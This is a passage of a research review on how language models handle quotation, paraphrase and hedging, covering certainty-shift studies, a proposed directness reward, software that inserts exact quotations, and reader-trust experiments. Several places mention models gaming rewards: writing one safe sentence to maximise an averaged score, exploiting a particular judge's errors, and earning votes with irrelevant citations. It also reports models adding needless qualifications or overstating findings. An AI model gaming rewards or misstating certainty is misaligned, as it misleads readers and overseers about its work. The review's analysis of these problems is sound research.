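The instructions for GPT-4o include an example in which a sentence spliced from two source sentences counts as a quotation. The answer sentence, about the Disney series *Bunk'd*, takes the date of the show's renewal from one source sentence and the date of its premiere from the other, and the example labels both links Quotation. This is reasonable if the label means that the wording is mostly borrowed, but putting the sentence in quotation marks would be a misquotation.

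The reward also gives the same penalty for labelling an inference as a quotation as for the reverse. Because quotations dominate the training data, this gives the model some incentive to choose "quotation" when it is uncertain, even though that label makes the strongest claim.

Finally, the labels are in tags, separate from the prose, so if someone copies a sentence into an article without its tag, only the wording can show where the claim came from.

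### Whether models keep "may" and "suggests"

Copying a sentence preserves words such as "may" and "the authors suggest", but models often change them when they rewrite it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to rewrite single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. A judge model then compared each original with its rewrite, without knowing which was which, and decided whether one expressed more certainty.

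The models changed the certainty of scientific findings in 38% to 64% of cases when paraphrasing them and in 44% to 75% when rewriting them as news. Most models raised the certainty more often than they lowered it, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Changes were less common in the radiology sentences, at 13% to 38%, but repeated paraphrasing made them more common. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five.

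Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of findings when it rewrote them as news, and GPT-5.4 changed 46%.

These figures depend on a judgement that people often disagree about. Agreement between the human annotators was only about 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect, though the judge model matched their average opinion better than a typical annotator did. The same model flagged a change in 24% of news sentences that people had written about the findings. Those writers had different goals and information, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models' rates are high even compared with journalism.

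In the news versions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Gemini model often used phrases like "Scientists have discovered". Such phrases still attribute the claim to someone else, but the verb presents a tentative result as an established one. A program that only looked for a source marker would miss the error.

Telling the models to preserve certainty helped only partly. With this and two related instructions, the average share of sentences whose certainty changed fell from 51% to 40% for paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news. The models now lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, which removed the overall bias.

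Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found similar errors in longer medical texts. They marked 9,184 phrases in 1,200 clinical documents in which a word such as "possible", "likely" or "no" applies to a diagnosis or finding. Three models then summarised the documents for doctors or rewrote them for patients. When a model still mentioned the finding, it kept the original level of certainty in only 34% to 46% of cases and made the statement definite in 38% to 45%. An instruction to preserve hedges raised the best result to 62.5%.

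The models seem to recognise hedges better than they keep them. When Du and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash only to classify the level of certainty, it was correct 78% of the time. The programs that built the test also made mistakes. Two reviewers checked a sample of the marked phrases and judged about 82% correct.

A summary can also overstate a result without dropping a hedge. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles, looking for changes such as "the treatment helped most participants" becoming "the treatment helps". For medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by expert human writers. Asking the models for accuracy raised the odds for summaries of abstracts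 by about 90%. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the original abstracts in this respect.

Widespread use of AI for writing may already be affecting published papers. According to *SciZoom* (2026), hedging words became 23% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use, while assertive words stayed level. This is a correlation, so other changes in the field could have contributed.

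#### When models add too much caution

Newer models can make the opposite error. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, had twelve models revise 77 paragraphs from papers written before ChatGPT. When asked for a paragraph that would hold up under peer review, GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the authors' claims and retracted another 8%, while Claude Opus 5.5 softened 12% and retracted almost none. When asked only to polish the paragraph, none of the models added unsupported qualifications.

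Two doctoral students compared GPT-6 Astra's changes with the full papers. Most of the retractions corrected overstated claims, but most of the added qualifications gave a careful reader no new information. So the request partly determines what kind of error a model makes, and a reward that penalized only overstatement could produce more of these unnecessary qualifications.

None of these four experiments counts phrases such as "the authors suggest" separately from other signs of certainty. A model might keep "may" but omit who made the claim. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist question about whether a summary credits claims to the same people or studies as the source, without "generalizing to broader consensus".

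### Deriving a fuller reward

The definitions and results above suggest how a reward could cover both a claim's wording and its label as quotation, paraphrase or inference. The reward below is derived from them, and its numbers are illustrative and untested.

It ranks the relations by directness: inference is level 0, restatement is level 1 and quotation is level 2. A judge model first identifies the level at which a sentence is presented. It does this without seeing the source, using quotation marks, reporting phrases such as "the page says", and signs of a conclusion such as "this implies". A plain sentence with a citation counts as a restatement, because most readers will take it as one. Judging the prose also prevents a model from labeling a sentence correctly in a tag while using the wrong verb in the sentence itself.

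The second step is to establish the actual level. As before, *u* is the sentence and *Q* is the cited source text.

| Actual level | Check |
|---|---|
| 2, Quotation | *Q* ⇒ *u*, and a verbatim match finds the wording in the named source |
| 1, Restatement | *Q* ⇒ *u* and *u* ⇒ *Q* |
| 0, Inference | *Q* ⇒ *u* only |
| Unsupported | *Q* does not entail *u* |

Summaries also meet only the condition *Q* ⇒ *u*, but trimming the evidence span distinguishes them from inferences. "Ganymede is 5,268 km across" does not entail the whole Cool Cosmos sentence, which also compares the moon with Mercury, but it does entail the part that gives the diameter, so it counts as a restatement of that part. The inference that no moon is wider than 5,268 km doesn't entail any part of either supporting page, so it stays at level 0. A summary with several points would need a separate span for each. GenProve's triples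 identify whole sentences, which is too coarse for this.

Trimming can remove a hedge. If the source reads "the drug may have shortened colds", a program could cut the span to "shortened colds" and accept the claim that the drug did shorten them. The check for *Q* ⇒ *u* should therefore use the full passage, including any hedges, and only the reverse check should use the trimmed span. The first check then rejects claims that are more certain than the source, and the reverse check rejects claims that are less certain.

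The final step compares the two levels:

score = 1 − *a* × (levels overstated) − *b* × (levels understated)

An unsupported sentence scores −1 whatever it claims. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the penalty for overstating directness is four times the penalty for understating it. Overstatement deserves the higher penalty because it can lead a reader to repeat words or claims that the source does not contain. Understatement mostly makes the reader do some unnecessary checking.

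The ratio also sets how sure the model must be before it claims the more direct relation. Suppose a supported sentence is a restatement with probability *p* and otherwise an inference. Marking it as a restatement earns 1 − *a*(1 − *p*) on average, and marking it as an inference earns 1 − *bp*. The first is higher when:

*p* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

With the values above, the model should present a claim as the source's own only if it is more than 80% sure. Equal penalties would lower the threshold to 50%. If *b* were 0, a model could introduce every claim with "this implies" without penalty.

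### Three sentences scored

The table shows this score for three sentences about Ganymede. The cited text supports the claim in each one, so only the marking affects the score.

| Sentence | Claimed level | Actual level | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA writes that Ganymede is "the biggest of all the solar system's moons". | Quotation (2) | Restatement (1) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| NASA and Cool Cosmos report that no moon in the solar system is wider than 5,268 km. | Restatement (1) | Inference (0) | 1 − 1 = 0 |
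| The Cool Cosmos page implies that Ganymede is 5,268 km across. | Inference (0) | Restatement (1) | 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 |

Each sentence would score 1 after a small correction. The first needs its quotation marks removed, the second should say that the two pages together imply the claim, and the third should use "says" instead of "implies". GRPO training would therefore favour the better marker without changing the facts. Putting an inference in quotation marks overstates its directness by two levels and scores −1, the same as an invention.

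If the reward were just an average of these scores, a model could still write one safe sentence and stop, a shortcut that GenProve's results suggest. The full reward therefore also needs to measure how many of the necessary points an answer covers. It needs to limit copying too, because models rewarded for support tend to fill their answers with copied sentences.

### A test for marking

A good test would use pairs of sources that support the same claim in different ways. In one version, a page would include an explicit statement that no moon is wider than 5,268 km. In the other, the model would have to infer this by combining the NASA and Cool Cosmos sentences. The correct answer is the same in both, but the marker should change from "the page says" to "the pages imply". A model that has only learned to sound cautious would use the same phrase for both.

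The test should accept any passage that supports the claim, even if the reference answer cites a different one. Otherwise it would repeat the problem with GPT-5's F1. It should also report three error rates separately: the share of quotations that fail the verbatim match, the share of claims that lack support, and the share of sentences that overstate or understate how directly they follow the source. A single average could hide the fact that a model copies quotations perfectly but presents its inferences as paraphrases.

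Some of the sources used to test hedging should make tentative claims and others firm ones, so that a model can't score well by always sounding confident or always sounding cautious. The judge model should differ from the one used in training, because a model can learn to exploit a particular judge's mistakes.

People would still have to check a sample, and they won't always agree. The moderate agreement between annotators in TROVE suggests that some sentences have no single correct label, and clearer definitions would resolve only some of the disagreement. For borderline cases such as "Ganymede is more than 5,000 km wide", the test could accept either label and apply penalties only where annotators clearly agree.

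## Software that inserts the quotation itself

Training makes exact quotation more likely but can't guarantee it. Software can guarantee it if the model only chooses the passage and a program supplies the words. Willison credits Matt Yeung with an early description of this approach, under the name "Deterministic Quoting". Developers have built it in three main ways: the model gives the number of a passage, a program blocks every word that departs from the source, or the model selects its evidence before it writes.

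### Pointing to a numbered sentence

In 2025 Anthropic launched Citations, a feature for programmers who build on its Claude models. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Citations*, the software first splits each document into sentences, which the model receives with the user's question. As the model writes its answer, it adds pointers in a fixed format. The software converts each pointer into a location and the text found there, so the model never retypes the passage.

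In the documentation's main example, the whole document is "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and the user asks about the two colours.

| Model's own words | Location in the document | Text the software copies |
|---|---|---|
| the grass is green | Characters 0 to 20 | "The grass is green. " |
| the sky is blue | Characters 20 to 36 | "The sky is blue." |

The software counts characters from zero, and each passage ends just before the character at the second number, so the first passage includes the space after the full stop. For PDFs, the software gives page numbers instead.

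The software controls only the right-hand column. In another example, the model writes "water is essential" and the copied text is "Water is essential for life." That difference is harmless, but the software would also accept a pointer to a sentence that doesn't support the claim.

An earlier version of the page, also by Anthropic, said that citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers", but did not guarantee a citation for every claim. The current version tells programmers who extract several values from a document to check that each value has a citation. It also warns that asking for only JSON, a strict data format, may produce few or no citations.

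A model that can only point to whole sentences cannot make some misleading cuts, such as shortening NASA's sentence to "Ganymede is the largest ... planet". It could still cite a whole sentence out of context, as ABC did with Frederick Price's sermon. Most research systems use larger units. Schreieder and colleagues found that 43% of studies cited whole documents, 40% cited paragraphs and 12% cited single sentences.

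Anthropic also reports that Citations finds relevant passages better than prompting does. In the company's internal tests, it improved recall by up to 15%, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Grounds Claude Outputs with New Seamless Citations Feature*.

Independent researchers have measured how well models choose passages in a system that shows readers only copied text. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied the system to more than 100,000 papers on language technology. They tested models on 100 pairs of a search query and a passage, with the useful words marked by hand. The best model, a small classifier that labels each token as useful or not, had an F1 of 53.6. About 65% of the words it selected were useful, and it found 45% of the useful words. The best large language model had an F1 of 48.7.

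Some of the errors were quotations unrelated to the query. One query asked how many training examples remained after researchers reduced a hate-speech dataset. The passage did not mention a reduction, but four of the systems quoted from it other details about the data. The low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the task, since even the annotators, who co-wrote the paper, found it hard to decide which words were useful.

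### Blocking words that are not in the source

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In restricted decoding, a program sets that probability to zero for any token that would make the quotation differ from the source. GopherCite, by Menick and colleagues, used this method, with special tokens to switch the restriction on and off.

Suppose the source consists of two fragments, "Jupiter's moon Ganymede is the largest moon in our solar system" and "Ganymede has a diameter of 3270 miles (5,268 km)". The table treats each word as one token.

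| Quotation so far | Words the program allows next |
|---|---|
| (nothing) | Any word in either fragment |
| Ganymede | is, has |
| Ganymede has | a |
| Ganymede has a | diameter |

If the model assigns probabilities of 60% to "measures", 30% to "has" and 10% to "is" as the next word after "Ganymede", the program removes "measures" and rescales the others to 75% and 25%. This prevents the model from writing the altered quotation "Ganymede measures 5,268 km across".

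The program needs a fast way to look up the allowed words. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) uses an FM-index, a compressed index that can list every token that follows a given string. The time this takes does not depend on the size of the collection. *1-PAGER* (2023) uses the same kind of index to narrow a search. For example, once the model has written "Ten Commandments", its next search phrase must come from a document that contains those words.

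Unlike pointing to whole sentences, blocking lets the model begin and end a quotation anywhere, so it can produce a genuine fragment that means the opposite of the original. For example, the European Parliament said that its membership criteria "are not up for negotiation", and a restricted decoder would accept "up for negotiation" as a quotation.

Blocking also doesn't help much with choosing the passage. *PEER* (2022) describes a writing model that could not quote at all without help. With blocking and a prompt that marked where the quotation should go, it still did no better than a program that always quoted the opening words of the document. A version with extra training on artificial examples beat that program.

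The most detailed test is in *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), by Zhang, Gao and colleagues, a different team from the one that ran the clinical guideline test. They asked three small open models to reproduce particular passages from contracts, scientific papers and computer code, as well as long random strings. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the requested text exactly, ignoring whitespace. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three models.

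| Method | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 13.7 | 62.3 | 76.9 | 54.5 | 51.9 |
| Blocking | 0.0 | 62.5 | 89.4 | 54.5 | 51.6 |
| CopyGen | 23.6 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 88.4 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.0 | 90.6 | 98.3 | 81.3 | 91.3 |
| Fine-tuning and CopyGen | 95.3 | 90.8 | 99.0 | 95.7 | 95.2 |

Blocking helped with code but made no difference on average. Zhang and colleagues explain that blocking can't reliably detect where the requested passage starts and stops. It failed on every contract, for which the model had to put the clauses inside JSON. JSON uses backslashes to write line breaks and quotation marks, and a program that allows only the source's characters would probably reject them.

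CopyGen, the team's own method, concentrates on the stopping point. Once the model has reproduced a few tokens of the source, a small trained component decides whether to continue copying and proposes a length. The program then goes through the proposed text and calculates a margin for each token:

margin = model's score for the source's next token − its highest score for any other token

A second trained component adjusts each margin, and the program copies up to the first token whose adjusted margin is zero or below. The model can then resume ordinary writing. This makes CopyGen more accurate than blocking, but it can't guarantee an exact quotation, because the model may still write a token that is not in the source. CopyGen also depends on suitable training data. When trained only on papers and code, it left Qwen3-8B's score on contracts unchanged at 16.3%.

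These scores are much lower than those in the clinical test, where models chose their own short quotations and copied them almost perfectly. This task was different because an exact copy counted as wrong if it ran one sentence too long. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a leading open-weight model, got only 56.0% of the contracts right.

### Choosing the evidence before writing

In the systems above, the model can decide what to claim first and look for a quotation afterwards. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed the order:

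1. The model copies out passages that seem relevant. A program looks for each one in the documents and discards any that it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. The model writes a sentence from each group, and the software cites that group as the evidence.

If the two sentences about Ganymede are in one group, the model might write "The solar system's largest moon is 5,268 km across", and the reader would see both passages beside it. The method does not label the sentence as an inference, though the two passages make it easier to notice that it is one.

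Human annotators evaluated a version that combined the last two steps. They compared it with ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes.

| Task and method | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, evidence first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answering questions, ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summarising several documents, evidence first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
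| Summarising several documents, ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

ALCE has an advantage on support because a whole document is more likely than a short passage to contain every detail. In the summaries written from selected evidence, annotators judged 109 sentences unsupported. About 42% of these were partly supported, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence or the one next to it. The model could pick up such details because it still saw the text around its chosen passages. Hiding that text would probably reduce these additions, but the model might then misread a passage without its context.

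*GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) makes the steps more explicit. The model first writes a short program that applies named operations to numbered source sentences: extract, paraphrase, compress and fuse (combine several sentences into one). Separate calls to a language model carry out the rewriting, and the software cites every sentence that went into the result.

As a result, every sentence of the answer has a citation. When GPT-4o cited in the ordinary way, 16% of its sentences on one set of questions and 36% on another had no citation. Citation F1 rose from 54.2 to 79.4 on the first set and from 54.0 to 82.8 on the second. The answers became somewhat less accurate by automatic measures. The share of expected short answers they contained fell from 42.3% to 41.0% on the first set, and word overlap with reference answers fell from 39.9 to 32.3 on the second. Wan and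 colleagues found a smaller loss when people or stronger models judged correctness.

The operation names resemble relation labels, and they come from the software's record of what it did, so the model doesn't have to describe its own sentence afterwards. If "extract" is a plain copy, the software can safely add quotation marks. The other names are less reliable, because a language model told to paraphrase may add something that isn't in the source, and "fuse" covers both a summary of two sentences and an inference from them.

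*LAQuer* (Hirsch, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2025) lets the reader highlight the part of an answer they want to check, such as "They deserve to know what they are eating". A model replaces "They" with "consumers" and looks for source passages that support the claim. If it returns wording that is not in the source, a program searches the source for the closest match.

### What exact copying leaves open

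| Design | What the software guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | The displayed text is in the supplied document at the given location | A claim has no pointer, or the passage does not support it |
| Blocking | Each marked quotation is an unbroken stretch of the source | The quotation starts or stops in a misleading place |
| Evidence first | Each selected passage is in the source | The sentence written from it adds something |

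None of these designs ensures that a quotation is relevant, complete or in context. In the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's quotations were already exact but often supported only part of a claim, so having software insert them would have changed nothing.

The model can name the wrong speaker too. A program could copy "balanced and fair" correctly while the model credited the words to Zelensky, as ChatGPT did. The source may also contain a false quotation, which the program would copy unchanged.

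The least obvious gap is in the prose around the quotation. A model could write that NASA calls Ganymede "a world of eternal ice" and attach a valid pointer to NASA's real sentence. The genuine quotation would then make the fabricated one more believable. To prevent this, the software can check that everything the model puts in quotation marks matches the source verbatim, with exceptions for titles and for words not attributed to anyone. Deleting the marks around unmatched text is not enough, because this may leave a false paraphrase, as in Rollo's corrected brief.

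### Scans, speech and translations

A program copies from a text file, which may differ from the original source. Anthropic's feature cannot cite a scanned page that has no extractable text. Developers can run character recognition first, but if it turns 3270 miles into 3210, the program will copy the wrong number. Conversion to text can also lose material. In Recski and colleagues' collection, it replaced figures and some formulas with placeholders, so the system could not quote them. Zhang, Gao and colleagues did not test documents with recognition errors or in several languages.

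For speech, the software guarantees only that a quotation matches the transcript, not that it matches what the person said. A pointer to a real transcript would still have stopped the *New York Times* reporter's tool from presenting its own summary as Poilievre's words. Anthropic recommends that developers divide transcripts into units themselves instead of relying on automatic sentence splitting. Each unit could contain one speaker's turn, beginning with the speaker's name. The name has to be in the unit because the software does not cite from the document's separate title and background fields.

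Neither pointers nor blocking can produce a translated quotation, because a pointer returns the original language and blocking would prevent the model from writing the translation. The software could instead copy the German phrase about Orbán and show an English version beside it, labelled as the model's translation. Readers who know German could check the translation against the original, but others would still depend on the model.

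### Guarantee or habit

Software can insert a quotation only if it has the source text, so it can't help when a user asks for a line from a speech and the assistant has no copy. Training could cover that case, for example by teaching the model to leave out quotation marks when it is unsure of the wording. But trained behavior can fail, and even after fine-tuning, the models in the copying test got about 9% of passages wrong when they were given the source text.

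A large index extends the range of text a model can quote. In *From RAG to RICHES*, the model can only write text that occurs somewhere in a whole collection. It can use what it remembers to find a passage, while the index ensures that the wording is exact. The model still can't quote anything the developer hasn't collected, such as a private letter or a speech that nobody transcribed.

It therefore makes sense to have software supply the words from documents that a user attaches or a search retrieves, and to train the model to choose the passage and describe how it relates to the claim. For other sources, the assistant should paraphrase and say that it could not check the wording. The model has to learn this mostly through training, because a failed search for a quotation doesn't show whether the quotation is false or just missing from the software's collection.

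## Studies of readers

Correct marking is useful only if readers notice and act on it. The most detailed evidence comes from Worledge and colleagues, who had people rate and check answers that ranged from lists of search snippets to free synthesis. Other researchers have tested whether citations make people trust an answer and how often people look at the citations.

### Seven systems and four kinds of question

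Five of the seven systems matched the operating points defined earlier. The extractive system only listed snippets of web pages, each about 1,000 characters long. For the quoted system, GPT-4 answered in word-for-word quotations from those snippets. The researchers generated each quoted answer ten times and kept the version with the fewest words outside quotation marks. GPT-4 then rewrote that version as a paraphrase, as a shorter "entailed" answer that could draw conclusions, and as an "abstractive" answer that could add information. All five answers to a question therefore started from the same snippets.

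In the sixth system, GPT-4 answered without sources, and Google's Vertex service then searched for passages to cite. The seventh was the version of Google's Gemini publicly available in August and September 2024.

The 480 questions were of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with the added instruction "Explain to a third-grader", questions that require facts from several sources, and health questions. Thirty-one Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each answer's fluency and usefulness from 1 to 3. They did not have to check facts, so the usefulness rating measures how useful an answer seemed. For each sentence, they then judged whether each citation supported any part of it and whether the citations together supported all of it.

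A timer ran while they made this last judgement. Because some people read faster than others, Worledge and colleagues divided each time by the same person's average for quoted answers:

relative checking time = time for this sentence ÷ the person's average time for a quoted sentence

### What synthesis gained and lost

Usefulness rose by more than 200% from the list of snippets to the answers from GPT-4 with Vertex. That percentage is hard to interpret. On a scale of 1 to 3, an average can at most triple, a rise of exactly 200%, so the calculation must use a rescaled score. The baseline is also the snippets, which averaged 236 words, rather than the quoted answers, which averaged 57. The rating instructions reserved the top score for concise answers, so long lists were bound to score poorly.

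The share of properly cited sentences fell by more than half over the same range. The table, calculated from the paper's counts of failures, shows where the share fell. The few remaining sentences had only irrelevant citations.

| System | Average words | Fully supported sentences | No citation | Partly supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 90% | 7% | 3% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 89% | 3% | 7% |
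| Entailed | 33 | 85% | 3% | 10% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 76% | 10% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 43% | 38% | 12% |
| Gemini | 48 | 17% | 70% | 9% |

The drop from quotation to an entailed answer was only five percentage points. It was much steeper for GPT-4 and Vertex, which searched for citations after writing the answer. The overall drop therefore mostly reflects when the system selected its evidence, and much less how freely it reworded it.

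Most unsupported sentences in quoted answers had no citation, which a reader can see at a glance. In entailed answers, most had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, and a reader has to open the source to discover this. Such partly supported sentences were about four times as common in entailed answers as in quoted ones.

Checking took longer as answers moved away from the source's wording. Paraphrasing the quotations added more than 40% to the time per sentence, and sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took about three times as long as quoted ones. Those sentences had 3.1 citations each on average, compared with 1.2 for quoted sentences, which explains some of the difference. But Gemini's sentences had only one citation each and still took longer to check than those of any system built on the shared evidence. The extra time also appeared among sentences that the citations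 fully supported, so unsupported sentences were not the only cause.

Quotation had a smaller advantage for whole answers. Entailed answers had little more than half as many words as quoted ones but took about as long to check, or longer.

All these times depend partly on the annotators' instructions, which said, "You can trust that every quotation is word-for-word from the cited source." The annotators only had to check whether a quotation was out of context. Someone using an assistant that sometimes alters quotations would also have to compare the words, which would use up part of the time saved. Quotation marks therefore speed up checking most when software guarantees that the quoted words match the source.

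Of 1,383 citations sampled from quoted answers, only three failed to support their sentence, all because the quotation was taken out of context. For example, one answer about India's constitution quoted the sentence "Right to property is legal right but not a Fundamental Right" from an exam question that asked students which of several statements were correct.

These systems date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a replication with newer models. Newer models would probably leave fewer sentences uncited. The problem of partial support may last longer, since Claude Opus 5 also had it in the 2026 clinical test. The checking times may also change less than the error rates, because much of the work is comparing a reworded sentence with its source, no matter how good the model that wrote it is.

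### Where quotation falls short

Most quoted answers received the top rating for usefulness. For each kind of question, Worledge and colleagues examined 25 to 40 of those that didn't and recorded what was wrong with them. An answer could have more than one fault.

| Kind of question | Quoted answers below the top rating | Too long | Facts but no conclusion | Unsuitable style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
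| Google searches | 31% | 38% | 10% | 3% |
| Explain to a third-grader | 28% | 44% | 8% | 72% |
| Several sources needed | 26% | 63% | 53% | 0% |
| Health | 19% | 80% | 8% | 0% |

For ordinary searches, about half of the weak answers occurred because the system found the wrong pages or missed the answer in the right ones, and better quoting would not help with either problem.

The third row shows a limit of quotation. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer correctly reported that one director was Argentine and the other British, but neither it nor the paraphrased answer said "No", whereas the entailed answer began with "No". Usefulness hardly rose from quotation to paraphrase for questions of this kind or for health questions, but it rose with the entailed version for all four kinds of question.

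Paraphrase also helped with questions for a third-grader. The quoted answer about how the Episcopal Church is organised used the words "bicameral" and "synodical", while the entailed answer compared the church to "a big team". The simpler style made the answer more readable, but it also introduced the claim that the church's leaders make sure everyone agrees. The citation didn't support this claim, since the quoted passages mention shared authority but not agreement.

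### When people prefer a search engine

The same paper includes a survey of 200 people, divided equally among four generations from Gen Z to the baby boomers. It asked where they would look for help with a personal medical problem, a trivia game, a tax return, and an explanation of a complicated science topic for a niece in third grade. Those who had used both search engines and chatbots preferred search engines when the stakes were high and chatbots for low-stakes tasks that take more research. They valued search engines for reliability, variety of sources and knowing where an answer came from, and chatbots for convenience and personalised answers.

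People could also choose a hybrid such as Perplexity or Copilot, but few had used one, so Worledge and colleagues left those responses out of the comparison. The survey therefore compares search engines with chatbots that cite nothing. Its results are a reason to show sources, but they don't establish whether people with a medical question would choose quotations over a well-cited summary.

### Trust in citations that nobody opens

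*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports the largest experiment on citations and trust. In March and April 2024, 4,927 American adults read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. They rated each answer on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7. One randomly chosen group saw the answers with reference links, and another saw the same text without them.

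References raised trust by 0.09 points and willingness to share the answer by 0.12. Both effects are small, and the effect on trust is less than a tenth of a standard deviation. Both are highly significant in the regression, but each person gave nine ratings. Li and Aral ran a stricter check by reshuffling the group assignments, which gave p = 0.03 for trust and 0.04 for sharing.

In one experiment, researchers replaced one reference in some answers with a broken link or an irrelevant page. Trust fell by 0.02 points, which could be chance, and the margin of error makes a fall much larger than 0.05 unlikely. The other references in those answers were good, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to an answer whose references were all bad.

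In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people each ask ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which were short and had no citations, one or five. Some participants saw citations that were search results relevant to the answer, while for others the citations were all random links from earlier participants' questions.

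Answers with citations earned more trust than answers without them, but five citations earned no more trust than one. The published test statistic implies that the number of citations explains about 0.7% of the variation in ratings, so the effect is small. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust above the level for uncited answers, unless people checked them. When people had checked the random citations, trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for uncited answers.

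Participants checked the citations of only 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.8%), and 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one. The study counted moving the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, as checking, so the share who read a source may have been much lower. People who checked also trusted the answer less, but the study can't establish whether their distrust came before or after checking.

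In Li and Aral's experiment, references added about six seconds and a third of a click per page. This counted clicks anywhere on the page, including on the rating form. The extra time came mainly in the first three questions, then faded. People who spent extra time on the first question were no better at noticing an invalid link there.

Both experiments used paid volunteers who had nothing to lose from a wrong answer, so someone with a real medical or legal problem may check more. Quotation marks may inspire more trust than a citation number does, but neither experiment varied them, so these results can't confirm it.

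### Votes that reward citations

Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, so if people prefer answers with citations, training can reward models for adding them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 such choices from people who asked their own questions to pairs of anonymous assistants with web search. People tended to prefer answers with more citations.

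A language model then checked whether the citations in about 800 of the conversations supported their claims. The coefficient was 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones. If two answers are otherwise evenly matched, a lead of one standard deviation in either kind corresponds to winning about 57% of votes. Voters evidently didn't distinguish between the two kinds of citation. But the analysis is correlational, and answers with many citations may have had other merits.

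Researchers seem to be more selective. When they voted on answers to scientific questions in *SciArena* (2025), they preferred relevant citations attached to the right claims. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 of those votes, controlling for length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while a similar lead in source diversity made it 1.8 points more likely to win. For literature reviews, however, *OmniScientist* (2025) found that having more citations was almost decisive. A literature review is partly a list of references, so voters may reasonably want more of them.

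Replacing the voters with language models doesn't solve the problem. The four models that Hou and colleagues tested could not open the sources, yet they favoured diverse citations more strongly than the researchers did. A reward based on votes or on the judgments of such models can teach a model to make its answers look well sourced.

### Links, highlights and labels

Linking individual phrases to their evidence makes checking faster, but it may also make readers less critical. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights facts in a question and the phrases in its answer that rely on them. In a user study with 240 cases, people judged whether the answer was correct. With highlights they needed nearly 25% less time, but they also became more likely to accept the answer, whether it was right or wrong.

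Li and Aral tested something closer to a label, colouring statements green if Google had found similar content online and orange if it had found conflicting content or none. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average and cut the time people spent on a page by about five seconds. Answers with only orange highlights scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. They report a loss of trust in both cases, but if the two versions appeared about equally often, these figures imply almost no loss for answers with both colours. That would be an encouraging sign that readers respond to what the colours mean and don't just distrust any marked text. However, people rated whole answers, so the results can't show whether they doubted the orange statements in particular.

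No published study appears to have tested whether readers understand labels such as "quoted" and "inferred". The closest research, on labels for AI-generated content, suggests that the choice of word matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews work in which people understood "AI Generated" correctly but took "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. In another study it reviews, a label on headlines lowered trust even in true ones, because readers assumed that AI had written the whole text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found a similar loss of perceived accuracy in a representative sample of British adults. Readers could likewise take "quoted" to mean "true" and "inferred" to mean "doubtful", although an inference from two good sources can be as certain as either of them.

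### Quotation or synthesis

These results are compatible with two positions on high-stakes questions. One is that answers should consist mostly of quotations, because readers can check them faster and fewer unsupported claims slip through. Worledge and colleagues recommend this where the sources already present the information in a suitable form, as when a lawyer looks for case law or a doctor reads a patient's history. They do not recommend it for every serious task. For example, a patient who needs a medical record explained in plain language needs a paraphrase.

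On the other view, people use an assistant for synthesis, and clear labels protect them well enough. Only 19.3% of the questions in Miroyan and colleagues' collection were requests for a simple fact, and most of the rest required something like analysis, advice or a combination of sources.

The low rate of checking weakens one argument on each side. If people look at the citations for only one answer in ten, faster checking helps them with only a tenth of answers, and a label that means "check this" may have little effect. The other argument for quotation still holds, because partly supported claims are most misleading to people who never check. Quotation restricts what the model can add, though the clinical test showed that it doesn't fully solve this problem.

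The stakes of a question are also a poor guide to whether quotation will work. Health questions had the highest stakes of the four kinds, and quoted answers did best there. Those answers were usually too long, if anything, but a better choice of passages could shorten them. Quotation did poorly when the reader needed a conclusion that no source stated, which can happen with low-stakes questions, such as those in a film quiz, and with high-stakes ones, such as those about a drug interaction.

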